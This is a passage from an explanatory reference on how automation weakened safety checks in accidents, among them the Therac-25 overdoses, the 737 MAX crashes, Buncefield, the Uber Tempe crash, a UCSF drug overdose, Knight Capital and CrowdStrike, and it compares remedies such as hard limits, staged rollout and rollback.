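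They also suspect commercial motives. Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting firm whose clients included British Airways and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a rival with a new method has a reason to call the old one outdated. Both sides therefore have an interest, which may help explain why the argument is so heated but doesn't settle who is right. Their own verdict is that the model remains relevant because so many people use it to good effect, despite its analytical limits, and that the quarrel over whether it is linear should be put aside.

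### Which layer failed, or how control was lost

Investigators have turned Reason's model into more detailed methods. *EUROCONTROL—Systemic Occurrence Analysis Methodology (SOAM)* describes one that starts with operators' active failures and works back to the latent conditions behind them. Underwood and Waterson compared another, used by Australia's transport investigators, with STAMP and AcciMap, a chart of decisions at every level from government down to equipment. They applied all three to the derailment of an express train at Grayrigg in northern England on 23 February 2007, which killed one passenger and seriously injured 30 people. The train derailed at a set of points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks, after the bars holding the rails apart had failed one after another.

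Asking which layer failed gives a quick answer. A track manager should have inspected the points on 18 February. He had agreed to combine this check with another inspection because access to the track was restricted, winter days were short and staff were few, but then he forgot the points. Nobody at a review meeting the next day noticed the omission, and the records showed the inspection as done. The natural remedies are a reminder, a second signature and a cross-check of the records.

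An analysis of how control was lost starts with the requirements that the parts of the points stay within their design limits and that maintenance correct any defects. On 7 January, staff found and replaced failed fasteners on one of the bars. The same joint failed again some time between 8 January and 12 February, and five routine checks in that period reported no defects. Network Rail, which ran the track, had no clear standard for dealing with loose fasteners and underestimated the risk of this design of points. On this view, the forgotten inspection is one fault in a system that had poor information about the condition of its track, and requiring another signature would have done little to improve that information.

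In fairness to Reason, the Australian method also identified the wider problem, with a chart showing that Network Rail's approach to maintenance weakened many safeguards at once. Underwood and Waterson concluded that all three methods took in the whole system, that STAMP expressed systems theory most clearly, and that the Swiss cheese model remains a workable choice. Their comparison is a weak test, however, because it covers one accident, Underwood carried out both the Australian and the STAMP analyses, and both men worked from a finished official report. Much of a model's influence on an investigation comes earlier, when investigators use it to decide which records to collect and whom to interview.

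The choice of question probably matters most when every component has worked to specification, as at Warsaw. An investigator who asks which layer failed may conclude that the pilots did, because they are the only part of the system without a specification. An investigator who asks how control was lost has to find out how the software had classified the aircraft's state, whether the pilots could see that, and what they could have done about it in nine seconds.

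## Accident reports on machines: radiotherapy, airliners, fuel storage and self-driving cars

The four accidents below involve a radiotherapy machine, an airliner, a petrol tank and a self-driving test car. In each, automation had changed who or what did the checking, and people had reason to believe that more than one layer of defence remained.

### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25, which Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling in late 1982, treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment, and a cone-shaped filter weakened the X-rays and spread them evenly. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The hazard was that the strong beam might come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

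*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) compares the radiotherapy machine with its predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. The computer on those earlier machines only added convenience to hardware that could work without it. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks, devices that keep a machine from running in an unsafe state. For the Therac-25, AECL gave much of this work to software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. The computer both moved the turntable and checked its position.

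AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It did include the possibility of the computer selecting the wrong energy, with a probability of one in 100 billion, but didn't explain where that figure came from.

AECL installed eleven machines, and six patients received massive overdoses. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation.

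| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Skin ulcer, later repaired; minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later |
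| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 25,000 in AECL's re-creation | Died three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill; died in April from complications of the overdose |

In the first Tyler accident, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the other fields, all within eight seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a flaw in the program made it miss any changes entered during most of that time. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the X-ray settings. The screen displayed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

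The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. The real dose was so intense that it overwhelmed the detectors, which gave a low reading. She pressed "P" to proceed. Her patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up to fetch help when the second beam came on. The clinic had a video link and an intercom to the shielded room, but that day the video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

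Serious faults forced a full reset of the machine, but the operator could clear a "pause" by pressing "P", up to five times. Operators did this routinely. A therapist at another clinic reported 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The manuals did not explain the fault codes, and an operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. She had the authority to stop the treatment, but nearly all her information about the dose came from the machine that was delivering it incorrectly.

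The best evidence for the value of the missing interlocks comes from a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago. It kept blowing fuses and tripping breakers whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. The physicist Frank Borger traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings, and found the same programming error as in Tyler. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, and nobody was hurt.

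The second Yakima accident had a different cause. The program checked the turntable's position only if a counter was not zero. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator seems to have pressed the "set" button when the counter was at zero.

AECL's early response weakened the remaining defences. It could not reproduce the fault behind the Hamilton accident, but suspected a small switch on the turntable and changed the design. It then claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn a few months later, the hospital's staff investigated her heating pad. Their physicist later wrote that they had not believed she had been overdosed because of the new safety devices and AECL's figure. AECL also told the hospital that there had apparently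 been no similar injuries.

In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to measure the turntable's position. AECL didn't install one until after the last accident. Its first remedy after the Tyler accidents was a letter asking clinics to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape the switch open. US and Canadian regulators and the machine's users pushed for the final plan, which included the position sensor, hardware interlocks on the turntable, and a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does. Any fault in measuring the dose would force a full reset.

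Leveson and Turner recommend that engineers keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and design systems so that no single software error can cause a catastrophe. But a hardware backup is not necessarily independent of the software. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and a few seconds

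Unlike the Therac operators, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners could feel that something was wrong, but they had very little time to work out what it was. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The hazard was that MCAS might lower the nose when it was not high.

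On earlier models, pulling back on the control column cut off any electric command that was trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled this cut-off for MCAS, which had to work while the pilot was pulling back. MCAS also used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, the vanes that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The remaining defence was the pilots, who could counter MCAS with switches on the column and then turn off the stabiliser's electric motor, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

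According to the 2020 report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this last layer was weak. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Indonesia's investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong. The same assumptions had made it seem acceptable to rely on one sensor.

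Lion Air's aircraft had a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. After take-off at 6:20 in the morning, the captain corrected MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft hit the sea less than 12 minutes after take-off. The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing had sent out instructions after the first crash. Their flight lasted about six minutes:

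| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:38:44 | The two sensors begin to disagree, eventually by 59 degrees |
| 8:40:00 | MCAS lowers the nose for nine seconds |
| 8:40:20 | MCAS acts again |
| 8:40:35 | The first officer calls for the cut-out switches, which stop the motor |
| Next two and a half minutes | The crew cannot correct the stabiliser by hand; the engines are still at take-off power and the aircraft is going very fast |
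| 8:43:11 | The crew has electric power back and briefly raises the nose |
| 8:43:20 | MCAS acts again, and the aircraft dives |

Indonesian investigators recommended that Boeing redesign MCAS and give pilots better information, among other changes. The version that American regulators approved in November 2020 compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

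### Buncefield: a gauge that stopped and a switch that never worked

At the Buncefield oil depot north of London, the supervisors had hours to prevent a petrol tank from overfilling but saw nothing wrong. Petrol that spills from a tank and breaks up as it falls can form a cloud of vapour, which a single spark will ignite. The traditional defence is a person who measures the level by hand and works out when to stop filling. Tank 912 instead had an automatic gauge that showed the level on a control-room screen and was set to trigger alarms at three successively higher levels. A separate high-level switch was meant to stop the flow even if the gauge failed.

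*Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), by Britain's safety and environmental regulators, describes the sequence of events. A delivery of petrol to a storage tank began on the evening of 10 December 2005. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and the screen kept showing the tank as about two-thirds full. All three alarms depended on the same gauge, so none sounded. The petrol reached the top at 5:37 and began to run down the outside. Just before 6:00 the flow into the tank increased sharply. The resulting vapour cloud exploded at 6:01, injuring 43 people and starting a fire that burned for days. Nobody died, probably because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring offices were almost empty.

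The independent switch did not work either. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The supplier hadn't made this clear, and the people who installed and operated the switch thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. The switch had been without one since 2004, a latent condition in Reason's sense.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and staff had sometimes freed it themselves without finding out why it stuck. Supervisors had come to rely on the alarms to know when a tank was nearly full. They had only one screen for the gauges and could see only one tank fully at a time. They also had limited information about the pipelines that fed the site.

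The screen and the three alarms counted as one layer under the rules of layer of protection analysis. The Major Incident Investigation Board, which the regulators had set up after the explosion, recommended that sites like Buncefield install automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge. Separation alone would not have been enough, because Buncefield's switch was already separate from the gauge and still needed someone to test it and leave it in working order.

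### Tempe: a test car and its remaining operator

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had data from the car's sensors, three cameras and the operator's phone, so its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the final seconds in unusual detail.

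The car was a Volvo XC90. Volvo had equipped it with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, as backups to a driver watching the road. Uber added its own driving system and arranged for Volvo's systems to switch off whenever its own was active, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for deciding between conflicting commands.

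Uber had also limited its own system's emergency braking. To avoid violent reactions to false alarms, the system held off braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If hard braking within its limits could no longer prevent a collision, the system would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The operator was therefore Uber's main defence in an emergency.

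Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's self-driving cars carried two operators. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier and gave both jobs to one operator, which let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber made the change less than five months before the crash, and that Cruise, a competitor, used two operators per car.

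| Seconds before impact | Car's system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | "Other" again, partly in the lane; plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; begins the one-second delay | |
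| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel |

The system had detected Herzberg early enough. But it discarded her previous positions each time it changed her classification, so it could not track her steady walk across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The car travelled about 60 feet during the one-second delay, then hit her at 39 mph.

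The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

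Uber could have known that operators were looking away, because each car had a camera facing the driver's seat. Managers seldom checked the recordings unless somebody had reported a violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

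Volvo later simulated how its braking system would have performed, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This is useful evidence about the layer Uber had removed, though Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, engineers from the two companies overcame the obstacles to keeping both systems by moving Uber's radars to another frequency and settling which braking command should take priority.

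Uber also brought back the second operator, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and removed the one-second delay. It resumed testing at no more than 25 mph. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require companies testing such cars to submit safety assessments, and that regulators evaluate those assessments. It recommended that Arizona approve tests only after reviewing each company's plan for dealing with inattentive operators. It also asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

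### Which checks had gone

The table uses the four ways of losing a check described at the start of this reference. The Therac-25 fits the first only loosely, because its software replaced hardware instead of a person.

| Case | Check removed or weakened | Way | Had anyone recorded it as a layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Hardware interlocks | Replacement | Yes, but the 1983 analysis left out errors in the software that replaced them |
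| Therac-25 | Operator's response to faults | One source; no longer looking | Not clearly; AECL gave operators no means of detecting an overdose |
| 737 MAX | Column cut-off; pilots' response | Replacement; too fast for the person | Yes, Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots |
| Buncefield | Supervisors' watch on the level | One source; no longer looking | Yes, with alarms and a separate switch behind it |
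| Tempe | Volvo's warning and braking | Replacement | Yes, and Uber switched it off knowingly |
| Tempe | Second operator | Replacement | Apparently not; the listed job was mainly taking notes |
| Tempe | Remaining operator | No longer looking; alert too late | Yes, as the main defence in an emergency |

Uber's second operator is the closest example here of an unlisted defence that a manager can remove by accident. A tablet could replace the operator's note-taking, but Uber lost a second person who could watch the road and notice that a colleague was watching television. Most of the other checks had been listed, but people were wrong about whether they worked, as with the switch at Buncefield, or about how quickly a person could respond, as with the 737 MAX. Listing every layer would have prevented only some of these failures. The layers also had to be tested under realistic conditions, and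 someone had to act on the results. Boeing did not act after its test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond.

### What accident reports cannot show

The Lion Air investigation includes a case in which the last layer worked, which accident reports usually lack. The day before the crash, the same aircraft flew from Bali to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, but the crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, turned off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log was incomplete, and the engineers who read it did not find the fault. Investigators learned of this recovery because the next flight crashed, and many others must go unrecorded. Leveson and Turner cite a finding by US congressional auditors that the Food and Drug Administration learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

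A report on one accident also lacks a denominator, the number of times the accident could have happened. Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, a total of some 560,000 miles. NTSB testimony to the US Senate gives 36,560 deaths on American roads in 2018, when people drove roughly 3.2 trillion miles, or nearly 90 million miles per death. Uber's rate on this route looks more than 150 times worse, but the comparison uses this route because somebody died on it, and leaves out the fleet's miles elsewhere. A single death is also compatible with a very wide range of underlying risks. Airlines can estimate their risk better because they have reliable counts of flights as well as crashes.

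The same gap makes it hard to judge the people involved. Operators at the Therac clinics pressed "P" after an unknown number of harmless pauses, perhaps many thousands across the eleven machines. Test drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks while the car was driving itself, but the report does not include how often they had to intervene. Without these numbers, nobody can calculate the miss rate for the operators or the drivers.

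One safeguard against hindsight is to rely on warnings recorded before an accident. The Hamilton consultant asked for a separate turntable sensor before four of the six overdoses, and Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones before its crash. These are better evidence of a known weakness than anything an investigator noticed afterwards, but they are incomplete, because a fair test would also count similar warnings at other companies where no accident followed.

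How much investigators can learn depends on what the machine recorded. The Tempe operator told them that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's data showed no such interaction, and records from the streaming services showed what had been playing. Investigators of the Therac-25 had far fewer records. There was no printout of the first patient's treatment because the feature was disabled at the clinic, and users later complained that the machine did not keep adequate records for diagnosing faults. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, there was never an official investigation, so only partial information is available about how AECL developed and managed the software.

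Even a complete log covers only the people who were there. The camera in Tempe recorded how often one operator looked away, but Uber employed 254 operators in that city alone. The 18 operators Uber caught breaking its phone rule are a minimum, because Uber rarely checked and usually did so after a complaint. Uber would have had to review a random sample of its recordings to find out how common distraction was. Researchers would also need to compare people doing the same task with and without the machine to measure how much of the distraction the automation had caused.

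## Accident reports on fast information systems: hospital orders, trading and software updates

The hazard in each of the next three accidents was an instruction: an order for medicine, a stream of share orders, and a settings file for security software. People were present at several points along the way, but the instruction either moved too fast for them to respond or reached them already approved by a computer.

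### An antibiotic order in San Francisco

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease came to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. He was supposed to take one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening, but a nurse gave him 38½. Robert Wachter, who headed hospital medicine at UCSF, reconstructed the error in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015), so the fullest account comes from a colleague's interviews rather than an accident investigation.

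The error began with the unit of the dose. Doctors can prescribe for children in milligrams or in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. As Salber explains in the book review *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, the pharmacist had asked the doctor to change her first order to 160 mg. The doctor typed 160, but the screen had kept the earlier order's unit, milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight. Each tablet contained 160 mg, so the number of tablets equalled his weight in kilograms.

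The software issued an alert about the dose, and the doctor overrode it. Her colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). This was poor advice, but the number of alerts makes it easy to understand. AHCJ's *Health Journalism Glossary* cites Wachter's figures of 30,000 alerts a month for UCSF's doctors and 160,000 for its pharmacists. At ten seconds each, the pharmacists' alerts would take about 440 hours a month. Most such alerts don't matter, but AHRQ reports that clinicians generally override even the critical ones.

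The hospital also required a pharmacist to approve every order before it reached a nurse (O'Reilly, *The Pharmacist*, a preview of one of Wachter's chapters). The pharmacist had asked for 160, and the order contained 160 with the wrong unit. Wachter said in a 2015 talk that the staff saw what they expected to see (Seegert, 2015, *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*).

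O'Reilly's *The Robot*, another chapter preview, describes a small pharmacy on the seventh floor where technicians still filled orders by reading a label and collecting the medicine by hand. A technician who had to count out 38½ tablets for one dose would probably have asked somebody about it. This order went instead to a $7 million robot, installed by the hospital in 2010, which sealed the tablets in bar-coded packages and bound them onto half a dozen plastic rings. Rough Type, technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog, quotes the pharmacist telling Wachter that the hospital had "eliminated the step of the pharmacist checking on the robot" because the machine was so expensive and so accurate.

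The nurse was covering a ward she didn't know. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the dose seemed large and she thought of asking the head nurse, but saw her busy. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system confirmed a dose of 39. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the tablets. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that he later felt "numb all over". He had a major seizure but recovered.

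The steps differed in what they compared the dose with:

| Step | Compared the dose with | Could it have revealed the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Preset criteria for doses | Yes, but staff overrode it |
| Pharmacist's approval | The pharmacist's own request and knowledge of the drug | Yes, if he had noticed the unit |
| Robot | The order | No |
| Barcode scan | The order | No |
| Nurse's judgement | Her experience of normal doses | Yes, and she did have doubts |

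A barcode scan checks the drug and the patient against the order, so it can catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient but not a wrong order. Under the rules of layer of protection analysis, neither the robot nor the scan would count as protection against a wrong order.

The scan also weakened the one check that was working, the nurse's suspicion that the dose was wrong. Wachter told WHYY, in *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, that the confirmation on the screen "was enough for her to go ahead". She seems to have treated it as a second opinion, when it only repeated the original order. This is automation bias, but it would be unfair to explain it only by her psychology, because the hospital had given her a device for confirming doses without making clear which errors it could not detect.

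### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trading

Unlike the nurse, the staff at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, had very little time to stop and ask. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its computers made millions of unintended trades. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

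Knight's order router divided each customer's order into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges until the customer had all the shares. An old function on the router, called Power Peg, did the same. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once an order was complete, and did not retest the function. From then on, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

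In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag started the new function on servers that had the new code, but still started Power Peg on any server that did not.

| Time (New York) | Event |
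|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician copies the new code to seven of the eight servers and misses one; nobody reviews the work |
| 1 August, 8:01 | Knight's system begins sending staff automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", 97 of them before the market opens |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without a stopping point |
| Soon after | Senior staff see a large position building up in one account |
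| During the next 45 minutes | Technicians remove the new code from the seven good servers, which then activate Power Peg as well |
| About 10:15 | The orders stop |

Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Staff had 89 minutes in which reading one might have prevented the accident. After the market opened, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares by mistake. It lost more than $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

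Knight had several controls, but most of them applied before an order reached the router. It had no adequate control on the orders the router sent out, such as a comparison between the shares customers had ordered and the shares the router was buying. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information did not reach the router. One rule capped the price of each order, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

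The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders, and the final position was more than 3,000 times larger. A person had to enforce the limit by watching a screen that did not display it, raised no alarm, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

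Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data for live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether others might send bad orders. Its compliance review mainly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked, which can't reveal a missing control. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

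The SEC's order also says that a simple second check of the servers could have averted the accident. That is true, but such remedies are most obvious afterwards. A limit on the router's output would have helped regardless of what caused the runaway orders.

### CrowdStrike: a file that passed its checks

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company released a faulty file of detection settings at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals.

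CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company sent new versions of its software first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind, so their administrators were a human checkpoint for software. Files of detection settings, which let the software recognise new kinds of attack, did not go through these stages, and administrators had no similar control over them. CrowdStrike released settings quickly because a slow response to a new attack leaves customers exposed.

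CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a definition file that listed 21 inputs for one type of detection rule, when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When a rule first used the twenty-first input, the software read memory beyond the end of its input list, and Windows crashed.

The mismatch had been present since February. It went unnoticed because the earlier rules had a wildcard in the twenty-first position, which allowed any value, so the software never had to look for one. The 12 automated test cases used wildcards there, as did the first four releases to customers, all of which worked. None of these rules could have triggered the fault, so their success did not show that it was absent, and more tests of the same kind would not have helped.

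The last check before release was a program called the Content Validator. It compared each new file with the definition file, which listed 21 inputs. The new rule also used 21, so it passed. Like the barcode scan at UCSF, the validator checked for agreement with a record that was wrong. It could have caught the error only by comparing the rule with the inputs that customers' computers supplied.

CrowdStrike gives three reasons for releasing the file: the stress test in March, the earlier successes, and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering* is harsher, saying that the company relied on the validator instead of a deployment strategy that tested how updates behaved on customers' machines. CrowdStrike had an interest in presenting the accident as a rare combination of faults, but its own two reports still include the most damaging detail,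 that a known safeguard was used for one kind of update but not the other.

### What the standard remedies would have saved

Engineers have four common remedies for bad instructions that travel quickly. They release changes in stages, set hard limits on what a system may do, make it halt automatically, and prepare a way back to the previous version. The estimates below assume one remedy per case and that it works as intended:

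| Case | Remedy | Actual harm | Rough estimate with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | Software refuses any single dose above a fixed ceiling | 38½ tablets and a seizure | No overdose, if the doctor then corrects the unit |
| Knight | Router halts when unwanted positions reach $100 million | Loss of more than $460 million | Loss of about $7 million |
| CrowdStrike | First release goes to 1% of the machines | 8.5 million machines affected | About 85,000 |

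The Knight estimate assumes that the positions grew at a steady rate and that the loss was proportional to their size. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, but the saving is so large that the conclusion doesn't depend on their being exact. The $100 million threshold is also invented.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a company first releases a change to a small group of machines, often called a canary group. It then waits and compares their crashes, errors and speed with normal levels. If nothing looks wrong, it releases the change to a larger group and waits again. Otherwise, it withdraws the change before most customers have received it. After the accident, CrowdStrike adopted this procedure for its settings files and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

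This would have worked well for CrowdStrike because the fault was common and quick to appear. The crash came the next time Windows sent the software a certain kind of routine message, so even a few dozen machines would probably have revealed the fault. A crashed computer may be unable to report that it has crashed, so engineers have to count the machines that stop reporting as well as those that send errors.

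Releasing an update in stages delays it. If it goes to 1% of machines, then 10%, then all of them, with an hour's wait after each of the first two stages, most customers get it two hours late. That hardly matters for a new feature, but it could matter a lot if the update blocks an attack already under way. A company can shorten the waits in an emergency, though people may then start to classify routine updates as emergencies.

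Small groups also tend to miss rare faults. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, a canary group of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including an affected machine. For a 95% chance, the group would need about 30,000 machines.

Installing new software in stages gives no early test if its use begins all at once. Knight copied its new code to the servers over several days, but the orders that used the code all began on 1 August. Starting with one server would not have been much better, because seven of the eight were fine. Knight would have done better to send a handful of orders through every server and watch the results. The 212 orders cost Knight an average of about $2.2 million each, so a single runaway order would not have threatened the firm.

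### Limits and automatic halts

Staging helps with changes, but not with a hospital order, which is routine work and reaches only one patient. A hard limit can protect against both bad changes and bad orders by comparing the instruction with something that does not come from it. For the Septra order, this could be a maximum single dose for the drug in milligrams. The robot and the scanner both agreed with the order, but the limit would have stopped it before it reached the robot.

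UCSF's software already displayed a warning about the dose, but the doctor could override it. One tired person can dismiss a warning but not a limit. Patients sometimes need unusual doses urgently, though, so the hospital must have a quick way to authorise them. It could ask a second person to calculate the dose from the patient's weight before seeing the doctor's figure.

Limits of this kind have to be rare. In Seegert's report, Wachter complained that the alerts did not distinguish serious errors from minor ones. AHRQ recommends ranking alerts by severity and letting only the most serious interrupt people's work. It contrasts hospitals with airliners, whose designers minimise minor cockpit alerts. However, software companies have been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear being liable if a patient comes to harm without a warning. Keeping alerts that nobody reads may protect these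 companies from liability, but it may also make hospitals less safe.

An automatic halt stops the software when a measured quantity passes a threshold, without waiting for a person. At Knight the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the account's $2 million limit within a second and $100 million in about 40 seconds. Senior staff saw the problem around the time the market opened, but no one could have diagnosed it and chosen a response that quickly. The threshold also has to apply at the last point before orders leave the firm. Knight's controls earlier in the order path could not stop orders that the router had created.

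CrowdStrike's software now has a similar but smaller limit, which checks that an input exists before the software reads it. This layer runs on the customer's machine and does not rely on the validator, so it can prevent a crash even if the validator has approved a bad file.

Whether it is safe to stop a system depends on the state it is left in. A broker that stops trading disappoints its customers and may still own shares it must sell. A computer that rejects new security settings keeps the old ones, which is usually acceptable for a few hours. If a hospital system blocks an urgent medicine, the patient may be in danger, which is one reason hospitals let doctors override so many alerts. Designers need to decide in advance which state is safest, because the people on duty will have little time to work it out.

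### Rollback

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier version that worked. Knight tried it, but this made things worse. Its technicians removed the new code from the seven good servers, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started Power Peg too, as the eighth had. The old code had once worked with the old orders, but it was altered in 2005 and nobody had tested it with the new orders. A rehearsal on a test system could have revealed the problem. Disconnecting the router from the market would have been a cruder but much safer response. Knight had no written guidance on when to do so.

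CrowdStrike's rollback was quicker and worked as intended, so computers that came online after 05:27 did not receive the bad file. But withdrawing the file did not by itself repair the computers that had already crashed. On 29 July, ten days after the accident, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many copies of its Windows software online as in the week before it. The company now plans to test rollback as well as release. A full test would include recovery on a machine that can't start normally.

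Rollback can restore software and settings, but it can't reverse 4 million trades or remove tablets that a boy has already swallowed. For actions like these, the limit or the human check has to come before the action takes effect. UCSF had a human check at that point, a nurse who had the tablets in front of her and correctly suspected that the dose was wrong. According to Seegert, Wachter's remedy was a "stop the line" culture, in which anyone who is unsure can halt the work without fear of punishment. The nurse would also have needed someone who was free to answer her question.

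## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Accident reports could not show how much of the Tempe operator's distraction came from the automation. Experimenters can measure such effects by giving people the same task with and without automation, and making the automation fail at chosen moments.

### Bainbridge's ironies

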